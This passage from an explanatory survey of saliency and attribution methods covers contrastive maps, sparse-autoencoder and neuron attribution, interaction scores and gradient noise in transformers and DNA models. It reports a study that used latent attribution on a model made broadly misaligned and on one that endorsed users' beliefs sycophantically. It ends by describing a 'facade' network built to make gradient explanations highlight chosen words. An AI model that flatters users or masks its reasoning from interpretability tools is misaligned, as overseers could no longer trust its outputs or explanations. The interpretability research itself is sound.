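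What a contrastive map shows depends heavily on the alternative word, and Yin and Neubig have a method for finding what a given alternative tests. They computed contrastive maps for common target words against 10,000 alternatives each, over 500 sentences per target, and grouped alternatives with similar maps. For the target "page", plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors" formed a group, although they have little in common except number. Contrasting "page" with any of them therefore probably tests singular against plural. By comparison, the nearest neighbours of "tabs" in the model's embedding space include both singular and plural nouns.

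The user can also restrict which positions receive a score. When a language model writes a long answer, its input includes the words it has already written. Nguyen used integrated gradients on short answers from OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, and found that the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score (ignoring signs) and the user's question 25%. If a summary contains an invented fact and the map highlights the preceding words of the summary, the source document may still have contributed, because the map scores the whole context. Nguyen suggests holding the generated words fixed and scoring only the prompt. This also changed the order of the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings.

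### Contrasts on real mistakes

More recent work has moved from grammar to the errors that models make on benchmarks. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied open models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families. They computed scores with a modified gradient × input that treats the nonlinear parts of the network as locally linear. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led back to a correct answer.

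That search was the hardest part. A failure qualified only if the replacement token led to a correct answer and the wrong token's logit was higher by more than 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. Only 17.0% of failures on long agent tasks met these conditions, compared with 19.6% in coding, 20.8% in instruction following and 40.7% in mathematics. Many errors build up over several steps, with no single token where the failure begins.

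In one of the usable cases, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma. With "," as the target and "and" as the alternative, the word "commas" in the instruction should count against the comma. It clearly did in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B, which suggests that the smaller model gave the instruction too little weight.

Tan and colleagues judged that the heatmap alone explained most of the usable failures in three of the four benchmarks. At most about a fifth of the failures in those three were usable, so the heatmaps explained only a small share of all failures in them. People made these judgements by reading the heatmaps, and two of the authors checked them. Many of the usable mathematics errors remained unexplained. For example, after "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4", the model ranked the digit 0 above 1, and knowing which tokens mattered doesn't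 explain how it got the arithmetic wrong.

### Scoring directions inside the model

Separating features that bear on the same decision requires looking inside the vector. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to approximate an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The error e is the part of the vector it does not reproduce. The earlier sum over features then applies to the learned directions. Direction i contributes f_i(g·d_i), its activation f_i times the gradient along it, and the error contributes g·e.

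In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used a version of this at OpenAI to investigate bad behaviour in language models. They started with prompts that a model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and proceeded as follows.

1. Record the vector a_t at each prompt token t in a middle layer, and the gradient g_t of the loss on one completion. The loss falls as the completion becomes more probable.
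2. For each direction d_i, compute how far the vector extends along it compared with the average vector ā over many prompts: (a_t − ā)·d_i.
3. Multiply this by −(g_t·d_i). The result estimates how much the loss would rise if the component along d_i returned to its average, so a high score means that the direction made the completion more likely.
4. Average over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the same quantity for a good completion of the same prompt, and average over all pairs.

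Measuring the exact effects of about 2 million directions would take a separate run of the model for each one, while the estimate needs only the gradient. Step 4 makes the same kind of contrast as "barking" versus "crying", but between whole completions. It also averages over tokens and prompts, which removes the positions, so the result is a ranking of features and not a heatmap. This averaging reduces noise. An ordinary saliency map can't be averaged across texts in this way because "the third word" means something different in each one.

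The first test used a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of completions to select the 100 directions with the highest scores. They then changed the strength of each direction while the model was writing, a technique called steering, and had GPT-5 grade the results. They compared these directions with 100 others, chosen because their activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. More of the high-scoring directions could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. A second test, on 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, gave the same result.

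The steering makes this much stronger evidence than a list of plausible features, because it measures an effect on behaviour without relying on the gradient. But it covered only the two shortlists and some random directions for comparison, so nobody knows how many effective directions both lists missed.

### What the directions leave mixed

Strengthening one direction raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, the largest increase in each test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, though their evidence for the name is slightly mixed. The output tokens most aligned with it include "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it produces aggressive and incendiary writing. But the texts that activate it most are, according to GPT-5, long political arguments, only some of them emotionally charged. It could be a single feature, or the autoencoder could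 have merged political argument and aggression, which often occur together. If so, the feature's high score combines two things, as a position's score can.

Overlapping directions can also get credit for the same part of a vector, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing keep the method simple by ignoring the autoencoder's own activations and projecting the vector straight onto each direction. For example, suppose d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the vector differs from the average by (2, 0), and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.25). Direction 1 scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, which is the whole estimated effect of the difference. Direction 2 still scores 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, although direction 1 already accounts for the entire difference. Some overlap is unavoidable with 2 million directions.

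The estimate also assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual and the average activation. If the output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero, so the score is also close to zero even if the direction contributed a lot.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. The error e can influence the output, but nobody can read it as a feature. One feature may split into several narrower directions, so that each gets only part of the feature's score. A narrow direction may also absorb part of a general one. If "plural" stops activating on "mice" because a direction for mice already covers it, the score for "plural" is zero there even though the word is plural. Someone also has to train separate autoencoders for each model.

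### Neurons as an alternative

Arora and colleagues propose using the model's own neurons. Each transformer layer contains a block, the MLP, that expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the list again. The neurons are the numbers in the expanded list. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the coordinates of the expanded list would change what the network computes, which is not true of the compressed vector. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the compressed vector, and switching to the expanded list cut the number of units needed by a factor of about 100.

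Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored every unit using the difference between the logits of the two verbs as the target, then kept only the highest-scoring units and set all others to their average values. If the selection is good, the model should keep its preference here and lose it when the selected units are removed instead. About 200 neurons passed both checks almost perfectly, roughly matching the best results with sparse autoencoders.

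The result depends on how the scores were computed. With integrated gradients over ten backward passes, neurons still did somewhat worse than autoencoder directions. RelP, which needs one backward pass and treats attention weights and some other quantities as constants, closed the gap. It also halves the gradient wherever two computed values are multiplied. In the earlier example of an output x_1·x_2 at (1, 1), this gives each position a score of 0.5 instead of 1, so the scores add up to the output. The sentences came from simple templates, with 40 pairs held back for testing in each of four tasks, so the number 200 is weak evidence about more complicated behaviour.

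A second experiment, in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, gives a better idea of what the neurons represent. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, so the token "Dallas" needs to supply more than the name of a city. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing each of the other groups also changed the model's top answer, except for the group representing the general idea of a state.

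The 23 neurons fit their group labels less neatly when examined individually. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The experiments are good evidence that the task needs few neurons, but not that each neuron stands for one feature. The other 234 high-scoring neurons also contributed to the answer, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

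### Pairs of positions

A second derivative can show whether two words in the input had to occur together, which contrasts and internal directions do not show. It measures how the gradient at one position changes when the input at another position changes. For example, the sum x_1 + x_2 and the product x_1·x_2 have identical gradient heatmaps at (1, 1), but the second derivative with respect to x_1 and x_2 is 0 for the sum and 1 for the product.

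Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, turned this into a score called Integrated Hessians. Integrated gradients gives each position i a score φ_i by averaging gradients between a baseline x′ and the input x. That score is itself a function of the input, so they apply the method a second time, to the score. For two different positions i and j the result is

Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ,

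with both integrals running from 0 to 1. There is also a term Γ_ii for each position alone, and all the terms together satisfy completeness.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores now distinguish the sum from the product at (1, 1). For the sum, each position receives 1 and the pair receives 0. For the product, the second derivative is 1 everywhere and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ_12 and Γ_21 are both 1/4. Each position also receives 1/4 on its own. Janizek and colleagues describe Γ_ii as the effect of a position after its interactions have been subtracted, yet in the product neither position has any effect without the other. So the pair score, which is zero when positions don't interact, doesn't capture all of their interaction when they do.

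Their text example is "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, the pair "not" and "bad" had a positive score, although "bad" on its own had a negative one. In the convolutional network, most pairs had negative scores, including "movie" and "bad". The pair scores show that DistilBERT had learned this negation and that the convolutional network probably hadn't.

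Many networks are built from linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues avoid this by replacing the sharp corner in each unit of the trained network with a smooth curve. This changes the outputs very little, but the scores then describe a slightly different network from the one in use. In simulated data with known interactions, their method found the strongest interactions sooner than most other methods. The exception, in one comparison, was an approximate game-theoretic method that would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each. The simulations had only ten inputs, so they don't show how well the pair scores work on text.

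A text of 500 words has 124,750 pairs, which is too many to read, and pairs don't cover groups of three or more.

### Larger groups

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for groups of any size without computing derivatives. They hide some of the words, run the model, and repeat this with many different selections. If S is the set of words left visible, the output can always be written as

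f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T),

where the sum runs over all groups of words T, and |S∩T| is the number of words in T that are visible. The coefficient F(T) measures the part of the output that depends on the words in T jointly.

In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score one word at a time treat "never" and "fails" as two positive words. Suppose the logit for "positive" is 2 with both words visible, −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and 1 with neither. The coefficient for the pair is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.5. The coefficients for "never" and "fails" alone have magnitudes 0.5 and 0, so nearly all of the effect comes from the combination.

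A text of 1,000 words has 2^1000 possible groups of words. SPEX depends on almost all of their coefficients being close to zero. It hides words in a regular pattern that merges the coefficients into a small number of sums, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. Each shift of the pattern either flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in its group. The resulting series of signs works like a message in an error-correcting code, and decoding it identifies the group.

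Kang and colleagues tested how well SPEX's coefficients predicted the model's output for new random selections of words. On long texts, SPEX predicted the output up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, its top-ranked group of three contained exactly the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is already heading away from the five people. In 92.1% of trials, the model wrongly rejected the statement that one should not pull the lever. Word-by-word scores attributed the error to both occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that these two words, together with "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The model may have been responding to the familiar puzzle, though other explanations would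 also fit this group of words. A group score identifies which words acted together, but not which of their features did.

The main drawback is the number of model runs needed, about 20,000 for a text with 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced it by a factor of about ten. They noticed that important groups usually contain smaller important groups. In two tasks, removing one word from a group with one of the largest coefficients gave another such group more than 80% of the time. Decision trees learn this kind of structure easily, so ProxySPEX fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked texts and reads the coefficients off the trees. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those of single-word scores, depending on the number of runs. For a text of 512 words, though, even the smallest number of runs they tested comes to 9,216.

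The search works for any parts that one can switch off. Butler and colleagues also applied it to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and could remove more heads using group scores than using single-head scores.

The shortcut should fail when a large group contains no important smaller group. Janizek and colleagues give the example of an output that is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. Neither input has any effect when averaged over the other's values, so a tree that picks one input at a time has no basis for its first choice.

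## Why are gradient scores noisy in recurrent networks, transformers and DNA models?

Contrastive targets and scores for internal directions both start from a gradient, so any error in the gradient carries over to them. Averaging reduces errors that behave like random noise, but not errors that shift the scores the same way every time, for instance by favoring positions near the end of a sequence.

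### Gradients that change between nearby inputs

A function can behave well while its gradient is close to useless. Take a model with a single number as input and the output

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x).

Suppose a model's output is x + 0.01·sin(1000x). The sine term never moves the output by more than 0.01, so the output rises roughly one for one with x. But the slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which varies between −9 and 11, and a change in x of about 0.003 can take it from one extreme to the other. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore get saliency scores of opposite sign.

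Deep networks can produce ripples of this kind by repeatedly folding their input range. Suppose a layer maps x to 2x when x is at most 0.5 and to 2 − 2x above that, which folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half. Ten such layers in a row produce a graph with 1,024 straight pieces whose slopes alternate between +1,024 and −1,024, although the output stays between 0 and 1.

That construction is an extreme case, but in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi and colleagues (2017) found a milder version in ordinary networks. In plain feedforward networks with random starting weights, the correlation between the gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth, until the gradients look like white noise. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make this decline much slower. Transformers have skip connections, so their gradients may be fairly smooth, but results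 on random weights don't settle what happens after training.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced for images in 2017, replaces the gradient at x with an average over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n)·[g(x + ε_1) + … + g(x + ε_n)].

Each ε is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As n grows, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at x is the model's average output around x. The blurring applies to the model, not the heatmap, so it doesn't average the scores of neighbouring words.

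In the ripple example, noise with σ = 0.01 covers several waves, so their slopes cancel and the average gradient tends to 1. With σ = 0.0001, all the copies fall on the same part of one wave, so the average is no better than the original gradient. Even at σ = 0.01, averaging only thirty copies would leave a typical error of about 1.3, because the individual slopes vary so widely.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested SmoothGrad on translation models. They used gradient × input to match each translated word to its source word and compared the matches with human annotations. These are their alignment error rates for English to German, where 0 means perfect agreement:

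| Network | Attention weights | Gradient × input | Gradient × input with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 40.1 | 40.5 | 33.0 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 47.5 | 50.2 | 36.8 |
| Transformer | 58.6 | 78.2 | 43.0 |

Smoothing helps every network, and the transformer most. Without it, gradient × input on the transformer is much worse than attention weights, so saliency's advantage over attention in translation depends on smoothing. Applying the same noise to the attention weights usually increased their errors, which suggests that adding noise doesn't automatically improve a score.

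The result depends on σ. Ding and colleagues used 0.15, after tuning on 30 sentences translated in the opposite direction, from German to English. In one example, the map stayed messy with smaller noise, and the matches were almost random at 0.3. They conclude that the transformer is so nonlinear that a local slope hardly ever represents its wider behaviour. That is plausible, but human alignments show which words correspond in meaning, and a model may rely on other words. Ding and colleagues themselves suggest evaluating saliency methods on tasks with a clearer answer, such as subject–verb agreement.

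Adding Gaussian noise is also a problem for words, because a noisy embedding is almost never the embedding of any token, whereas a noisy photograph is still recognisable as a photograph. In 512 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 per coordinate moves the vector by about 3.4, and training doesn't directly determine how the model should respond to the result. So SmoothGrad can replace an erratic gradient at a real sentence with a stable average over inputs that don't correspond to any sentence. If the two differ, the smoother map isn't necessarily more accurate.

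### Early positions fade in recurrent networks

Smoothing can't correct an error that every noisy copy shares. Recurrent networks have one of these. They read a sequence one step at a time and carry what they remember in a hidden state, h_t, and the last state produces the output. The first input can reach the output only through all the later states, so the chain rule gives its gradient one factor per step:

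∂f/∂x_1 = ∂f/∂h_T · ∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} · … · ∂h_2/∂h_1 · ∂h_1/∂x_1.

If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.8, 20 steps multiply it by about 0.01, so an input 20 steps from the end scores about a hundredth of what it would score at the end. If the factor is 1.1, 20 steps multiply the gradient by about 6.7, and the bias favours early positions instead.

Low scores for early inputs would be correct if the network had forgotten them, but a gradient can vanish while the memory survives. Consider the network

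h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t),

starting from a state of 0. If the first input is 2 and the rest are 0, the state jumps to 0.96 and stays there. If the first input is −2, it stays at −0.96. The first input therefore decides the final state completely. However, each later step multiplies the gradient by about 0.17, and after 20 steps less than 10^−15 of it is left. The state has settled into one of two stable values, and a tiny change at the start can't push it from one to the other.

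Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) use gates to retain information for longer. The forget gate, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of each memory value survives a step. The gradient along the direct path through the memory is multiplied by this number at each step. A gate at 0.99 preserves 82% of the gradient over 20 steps, while a gate at 0.8 preserves 1%, so how much the gradient shrinks depends on what the network has learned.

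In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue that the gates alone do not prevent saliency from vanishing. They generated sequences of random noise with 100 steps and 100 variables, then added 1 to a block of values in one class and subtracted 1 from it in the other. Only this block distinguishes the classes, so a good saliency map should highlight it. The table shows how accurately two networks classified the sequences and how well their gradient maps overlapped with the input.

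| Steps containing the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Overlap with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row is weak evidence against saliency. An accuracy of 53.4% is close to guessing, so the LSTM had learned almost nothing from the early steps and a map that ignores them is right. The second row is more damaging, since the LSTM could hardly have reached 98.6% without using the middle steps and yet its map missed them. (The overlaps look low throughout partly because the measure compares the map with the whole input, including the background noise. Even a perfect map would score well below 1.)

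The "input-cell attention" in the last two columns is Ismail and colleagues' remedy. At each step, the network computes weights over all the inputs so far, and the LSTM receives the weighted averages instead of the current input alone. Early inputs therefore feed directly into the last step, and their gradients no longer have to pass through the whole chain. When they applied this to only the last ten steps, the scores lasted longer than in an ordinary LSTM but still faded.

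They also trained both kinds of network to tell from brain scans which task a person was performing. In each recording, the person performed the task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, so those periods contained nothing useful for the classification. But in the ordinary LSTM's saliency map, over 70% of the values with scores in the top 10% came from the rest periods.

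Removing the values in that top 10% lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the values that ranked highest in the modified network's map lowered it by 6%. This is the best evidence in the study because it shows that the LSTM relied on measurements that its own gradients had ranked too low. The rest periods' high scores may still be correct as measures of sensitivity, since a change in the last few scans could disturb the LSTM's memory even if those scans hold no information about the task.

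Input-cell attention changes the model, however, so someone already using an LSTM would have to train a new network. The resulting map would explain the new network's decisions, and it would be informative about the old network only to the extent that both use the same evidence.

### Scores that do not add up in transformers

Transformers avoid the long chain because attention connects any two positions within a single layer, but they have a different problem with gradient × input. If its scores measure contribution, they should add up to the output, at least approximately. This is the completeness property with a baseline of zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, call it conservation and check it one layer at a time, testing whether the scores of a layer's inputs have the same sum as the scores of its outputs. They found that two parts of the transformer violate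 conservation.

Attention is one source of noise in transformers because its weights depend on the same vectors it averages. Gradient × input therefore counts a word's effect on the weights as well as the content it supplies. If the weights were fixed, attention would be linear and the scores would add up to its output.

The other is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the vector also doubles the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. Gradient × input is the rate at which the output changes as the vector is scaled up, and here that rate is zero. Ali and colleagues show that the sum of the scores shrinks by the factor

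1 − Var/(ε + Var),

where Var is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through. In many transformers a skip connection carries the vector around the normalisation and preserves some of the score. GPT-type models usually have a final normalisation just before the logits, with no way around it.

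Two small examples show how this affects a ranking. In the first, two positions contain the numbers 1 and −1, and each position's attention score equals its number. The softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. In the second, a simplified normalisation layer adds the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4), divides the result by its length, 5, and sums the two entries to give an output of 1.4.

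| Example | Score | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Gradient × input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| Attention | Weights held constant | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Normalisation | Gradient × input | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Normalisation | Divisor held constant | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The excess of 0.42 in the first row is the covariance between the positions' match scores and their contents, weighted by the attention weights. Ali and colleagues derive the general form of this term. It is zero only if match scores and contents are uncorrelated, which is unlikely when the model computes one from the other. If the attending word can also vary, the same covariance appears a second time.

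The third row is more misleading in a heatmap. Position 2 supplies more than half of the sum that the layer divides, but its score is negative because enlarging its vector also enlarges the divisor. The score is correct as a slope but describes position 2's contribution poorly.

### Holding the weights constant

The second and fourth rows show Ali and colleagues' remedy. After the forward pass, they treat the attention weights and the divisors as constants, then compute gradient × input as usual. This requires blocking the gradient at these two kinds of places but no retraining, and it takes no longer than the ordinary method. Arras and colleagues had earlier done the same with LSTM gates.

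The procedure is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Such methods pass the model's output backwards through the network, and each layer divides the amount it receives among its inputs according to a rule. Gradient × input amounts to one such rule, so Ali and colleagues could replace the rule just where it failed.

On a sentiment classifier, the new scores summed to nearly the model's output, with small gaps that Ali and colleagues attribute to constants inside the network. On a transformer that classified images of digits, the sum of the ordinary gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output. Ali and colleagues also tested the rankings by starting from an empty input, restoring its parts in order of score, and measuring how quickly the probability of the correct answer rose. Averaged over their nine datasets, about nine-tenths of the improvement came from the change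 to layer normalisation alone. This fits the theory, in which normalisation removes nearly all of the score and attention only distorts it.

Normalisation might also explain some of the 78.2% error in the translation transformer, where Ding and colleagues computed gradient × input without this correction. The average size of the gradient entries, without multiplying by the embedding, gave an error of 56.2% on the same model. Nobody has tested this explanation.

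Scores that add up to the output aren't necessarily correct. In the normalisation example, removing either position lowers the output from 1.4 to 1.0, so the two are equally important by that standard, but their repaired scores are 0.6 and 0.8. Holding the divisor constant is a convention for dividing credit for a shared effect between positions.

Holding the attention weights constant has a more serious drawback, because it leaves out a real influence on the output. Suppose a question mentions "capital", and this makes the model attend to "Paris" in a passage about France. Under this rule, "Paris" gets a score for the content that attention moved, but "capital" gets none for directing attention there, though it can still score through other paths.

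AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to keep that role. Where the network multiplies an attention weight by the content at a position, AttnLRP divides the score equally between the two. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the words that determined the match. Equal division is again a convention, though a reasonable one for a product. RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used to select neurons, combines the two approaches. These methods can therefore produce different maps for the same model and input simply because their rules differ.

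### First tokens as attention sinks

Attention weights have to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Many language models put the surplus weight on the first token, which every later position can attend to. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. The first token receives this weight largely because of its position, and its meaning may be irrelevant to the text that follows.

An attention sink can have a large gradient even if it passes on little content. Suppose one attention component gives match scores of 4, 0 and 0 to three tokens. The first receives 96.5% of the weight and the other two share 3.5%. If a change to the first token lowers its match score to 3, the other two tokens' share rises to 9.1%, which makes their effect on this component more than two and a half times as large. A model with hundreds of such components may be very sensitive to its first token for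 this reason alone.

Liu and colleagues applied the score that identifies which tokens affect the model's confidence to LLaMA-3.2 as it continued a random walk written as a list of numbers. They saw raised scores at the beginning of the input. The next value in a random walk depends on the current value and the typical step size, so the first few numbers should matter little. Liu and colleagues attribute the raised scores to attention sinks but did not test this separately. The early numbers could also have helped the model estimate the step size.

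Putting a neutral sentence in front of the text and recomputing the map helps check a suspicious first token. If the high score moves to the new first token, it came from the position rather than the word. Holding attention weights constant should also reduce the effect, since it stops the first token from influencing how much weight the others get. Many models add a marker at the start of every input. Leaving it out of the heatmap hides its score, but an ordinary word near the beginning can also act as a sink.

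### Directions in which no DNA sequence can lie

DNA models usually represent each base as a "one-hot" vector of four numbers, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the others. A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). The gradient also has four entries, and part of it describes how the model's output would change if all four numbers rose together. No change to a DNA sequence can do this, because the four numbers always add up to 1.

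Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that this part of the gradient can be arbitrary. The training data contain only vectors whose entries add up to 1, so the model's errors on them don't constrain its behaviour on other vectors. The model can predict well on new sequences, which obey the same rule, while its gradients contain a random component left over from training. In their experiments, larger random starting weights made this component larger.

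The correction is to subtract from each entry of the gradient the mean of the four entries at that position. Here are two invented positions, both containing the base A:

| | Gradient for A, C, G, T | Mean | Corrected gradient | Score of A before | Score of A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2.0, 1.6, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2, −0.2, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Position 2 | 0.9, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.9, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

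Position 1 ranks first before the correction and second after it. Its gradient entries are large but nearly equal, so the model's output depends little on which base is there. At position 2, A is clearly better than the other bases.

The subtraction leaves every estimated mutation effect unchanged. Replacing A with C at position 1 should change the output by 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4, and the corrected entries give the same result, −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. The corrected score of A estimates how much the output would fall, on average, if a base drawn at random from all four replaced A. The correction changes the baseline from a vector of zeros, which doesn't represent any base, to an equal mixture of the four bases.

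To see how common the problem is, Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between each gradient and the set of vectors whose entries add up to 1. The correction changes nothing at 0° and removes the whole gradient at 90°. Position 1 in the table has an angle of over 85°. In a deep network trained on artificial DNA, about 20–40% of the positions in a map had angles above 30°, and about 5–15% were above 60°. Networks trained on real measurements of where proteins bind to DNA gave similar figures.

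The artificial sequences were 200 bases long and contained known binding patterns, so the correct map was known. Majdandzic and colleagues trained four network designs 50 times each from different starting weights. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the correct one on all three similarity measures, for plain gradients as well as for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Positions with large angles improved most. Scores inside the known patterns became more accurate, and spurious scores in the background shrank.

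Nobody knows the correct map for the real binding data, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map of 50 networks as a substitute. The correction moved individual maps towards that average. This is good evidence that it removes noise that differs between networks, but the comparison could not reveal an error shared by all 50. The maps printed in the article are less informative because many were chosen for their large angles and clear improvement. Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge that the change is often subtle, because many of the large angles occur at positions with low scores. They still recommend always applying the correction, which takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse.

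Some directions without data remain after the correction. Real sequences contain only pure bases, so the training data never include a vector that is half A and half C, even though its entries add up to 1. Training constrains the model's output at A and at C but not between them, and the corrected gradient is still the slope at one end of this unconstrained range. Computing the model's output for each possible mutation avoids the problem but takes three extra runs per base.

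The same idea can be applied to text, because looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table. Ding and colleagues use this to derive gradient × input, since the entry of the one-hot gradient for the actual word equals g·x. Subtracting the mean over the vocabulary, as in the DNA correction, would turn this into g·(x − m), where m is the average embedding of all tokens. The DNA average covers four bases that could all plausibly occur at a given position, whereas the average for a language model would cover more than 100,000 tokens, nearly all of which would make the sentence nonsensical.

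## Do the scores stay the same when the model's behaviour does?

For both text and DNA, training constrains a network's outputs at real inputs but leaves its gradients between those inputs largely unconstrained. Two models can therefore give the same output for every sentence anyone tries and still produce different saliency heatmaps.

Two classifiers can make the same prediction for different reasons. If one calls a review positive because of "deftly" and the other because of "suspense", their saliency maps should differ. If both rely on the same words and their maps still differ, at least one map is misleading.

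### Adding the same amount to every logit

The simplest case needs no experiment. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding any function h(x) to all of them leaves the probabilities exactly as they were:

e^(f_i + h) / Σ_j e^(f_j + h) = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j).

But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇h, and h can be anything. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own, although a large share of saliency maps use one.

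Here are invented gradient × input scores for two words in a film review. The function h adds 3 to the score of "the" for every target.

| Word | "positive" | "negative" | "positive" plus h | "negative" plus h | Difference, with or without h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| good | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Adding h to both answers' logits makes the word "the" rank first in saliency for both, although the classifier's probabilities don't change. Saliency for a contrastive target, the difference between the two logits, doesn't change either, because ∇h cancels.

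Language models have room for such an h. Adding the same vector c to every row of the final matrix adds c·y to every logit, and the training loss, which depends only on probabilities, doesn't determine c. (Some models use one table for both the input embeddings and the output rows. There, c would change the inputs too.)

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps for a logit highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whatever the class, while heatmaps for a probability didn't change. That alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two ordinary training runs could also differ in this way. Nguyen's rank correlation of only 0.57 between logit and log-probability scores suggests that the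 part shared by all logits can affect scores in a real language model.

It's a bit puzzling, then, that maps for single logits often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logit also measures, roughly, how typical the input is of a class. They trained image classifiers to strengthen or weaken this link between logit and typicality, and the gradients became more or less structured accordingly. If they are right, a sensible map for "positive" may show what makes the text resemble a positive review rather than what made the model choose "positive" over "negative".

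I would count this case against the map because the change doesn't affect any prediction. Using a log-probability or a difference between logits is an easy way to avoid the problem.

### A second network that takes over the gradient

Changing the target doesn't protect against someone who builds a model to mislead. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, took a BERT classifier and added the output of a small second transformer, which they call a facade. They trained the facade to minimise

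−1000·Σ_{j∈A} a_j − H(g).

Here a_j is position j's share of the total gradient × input score, ignoring signs, and A is the set of positions the builder wants to highlight. H(g) is the entropy of the facade's output, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. Minimising the expression therefore produces a network that gives all answers nearly equal probability and has its gradients concentrated on the chosen positions.

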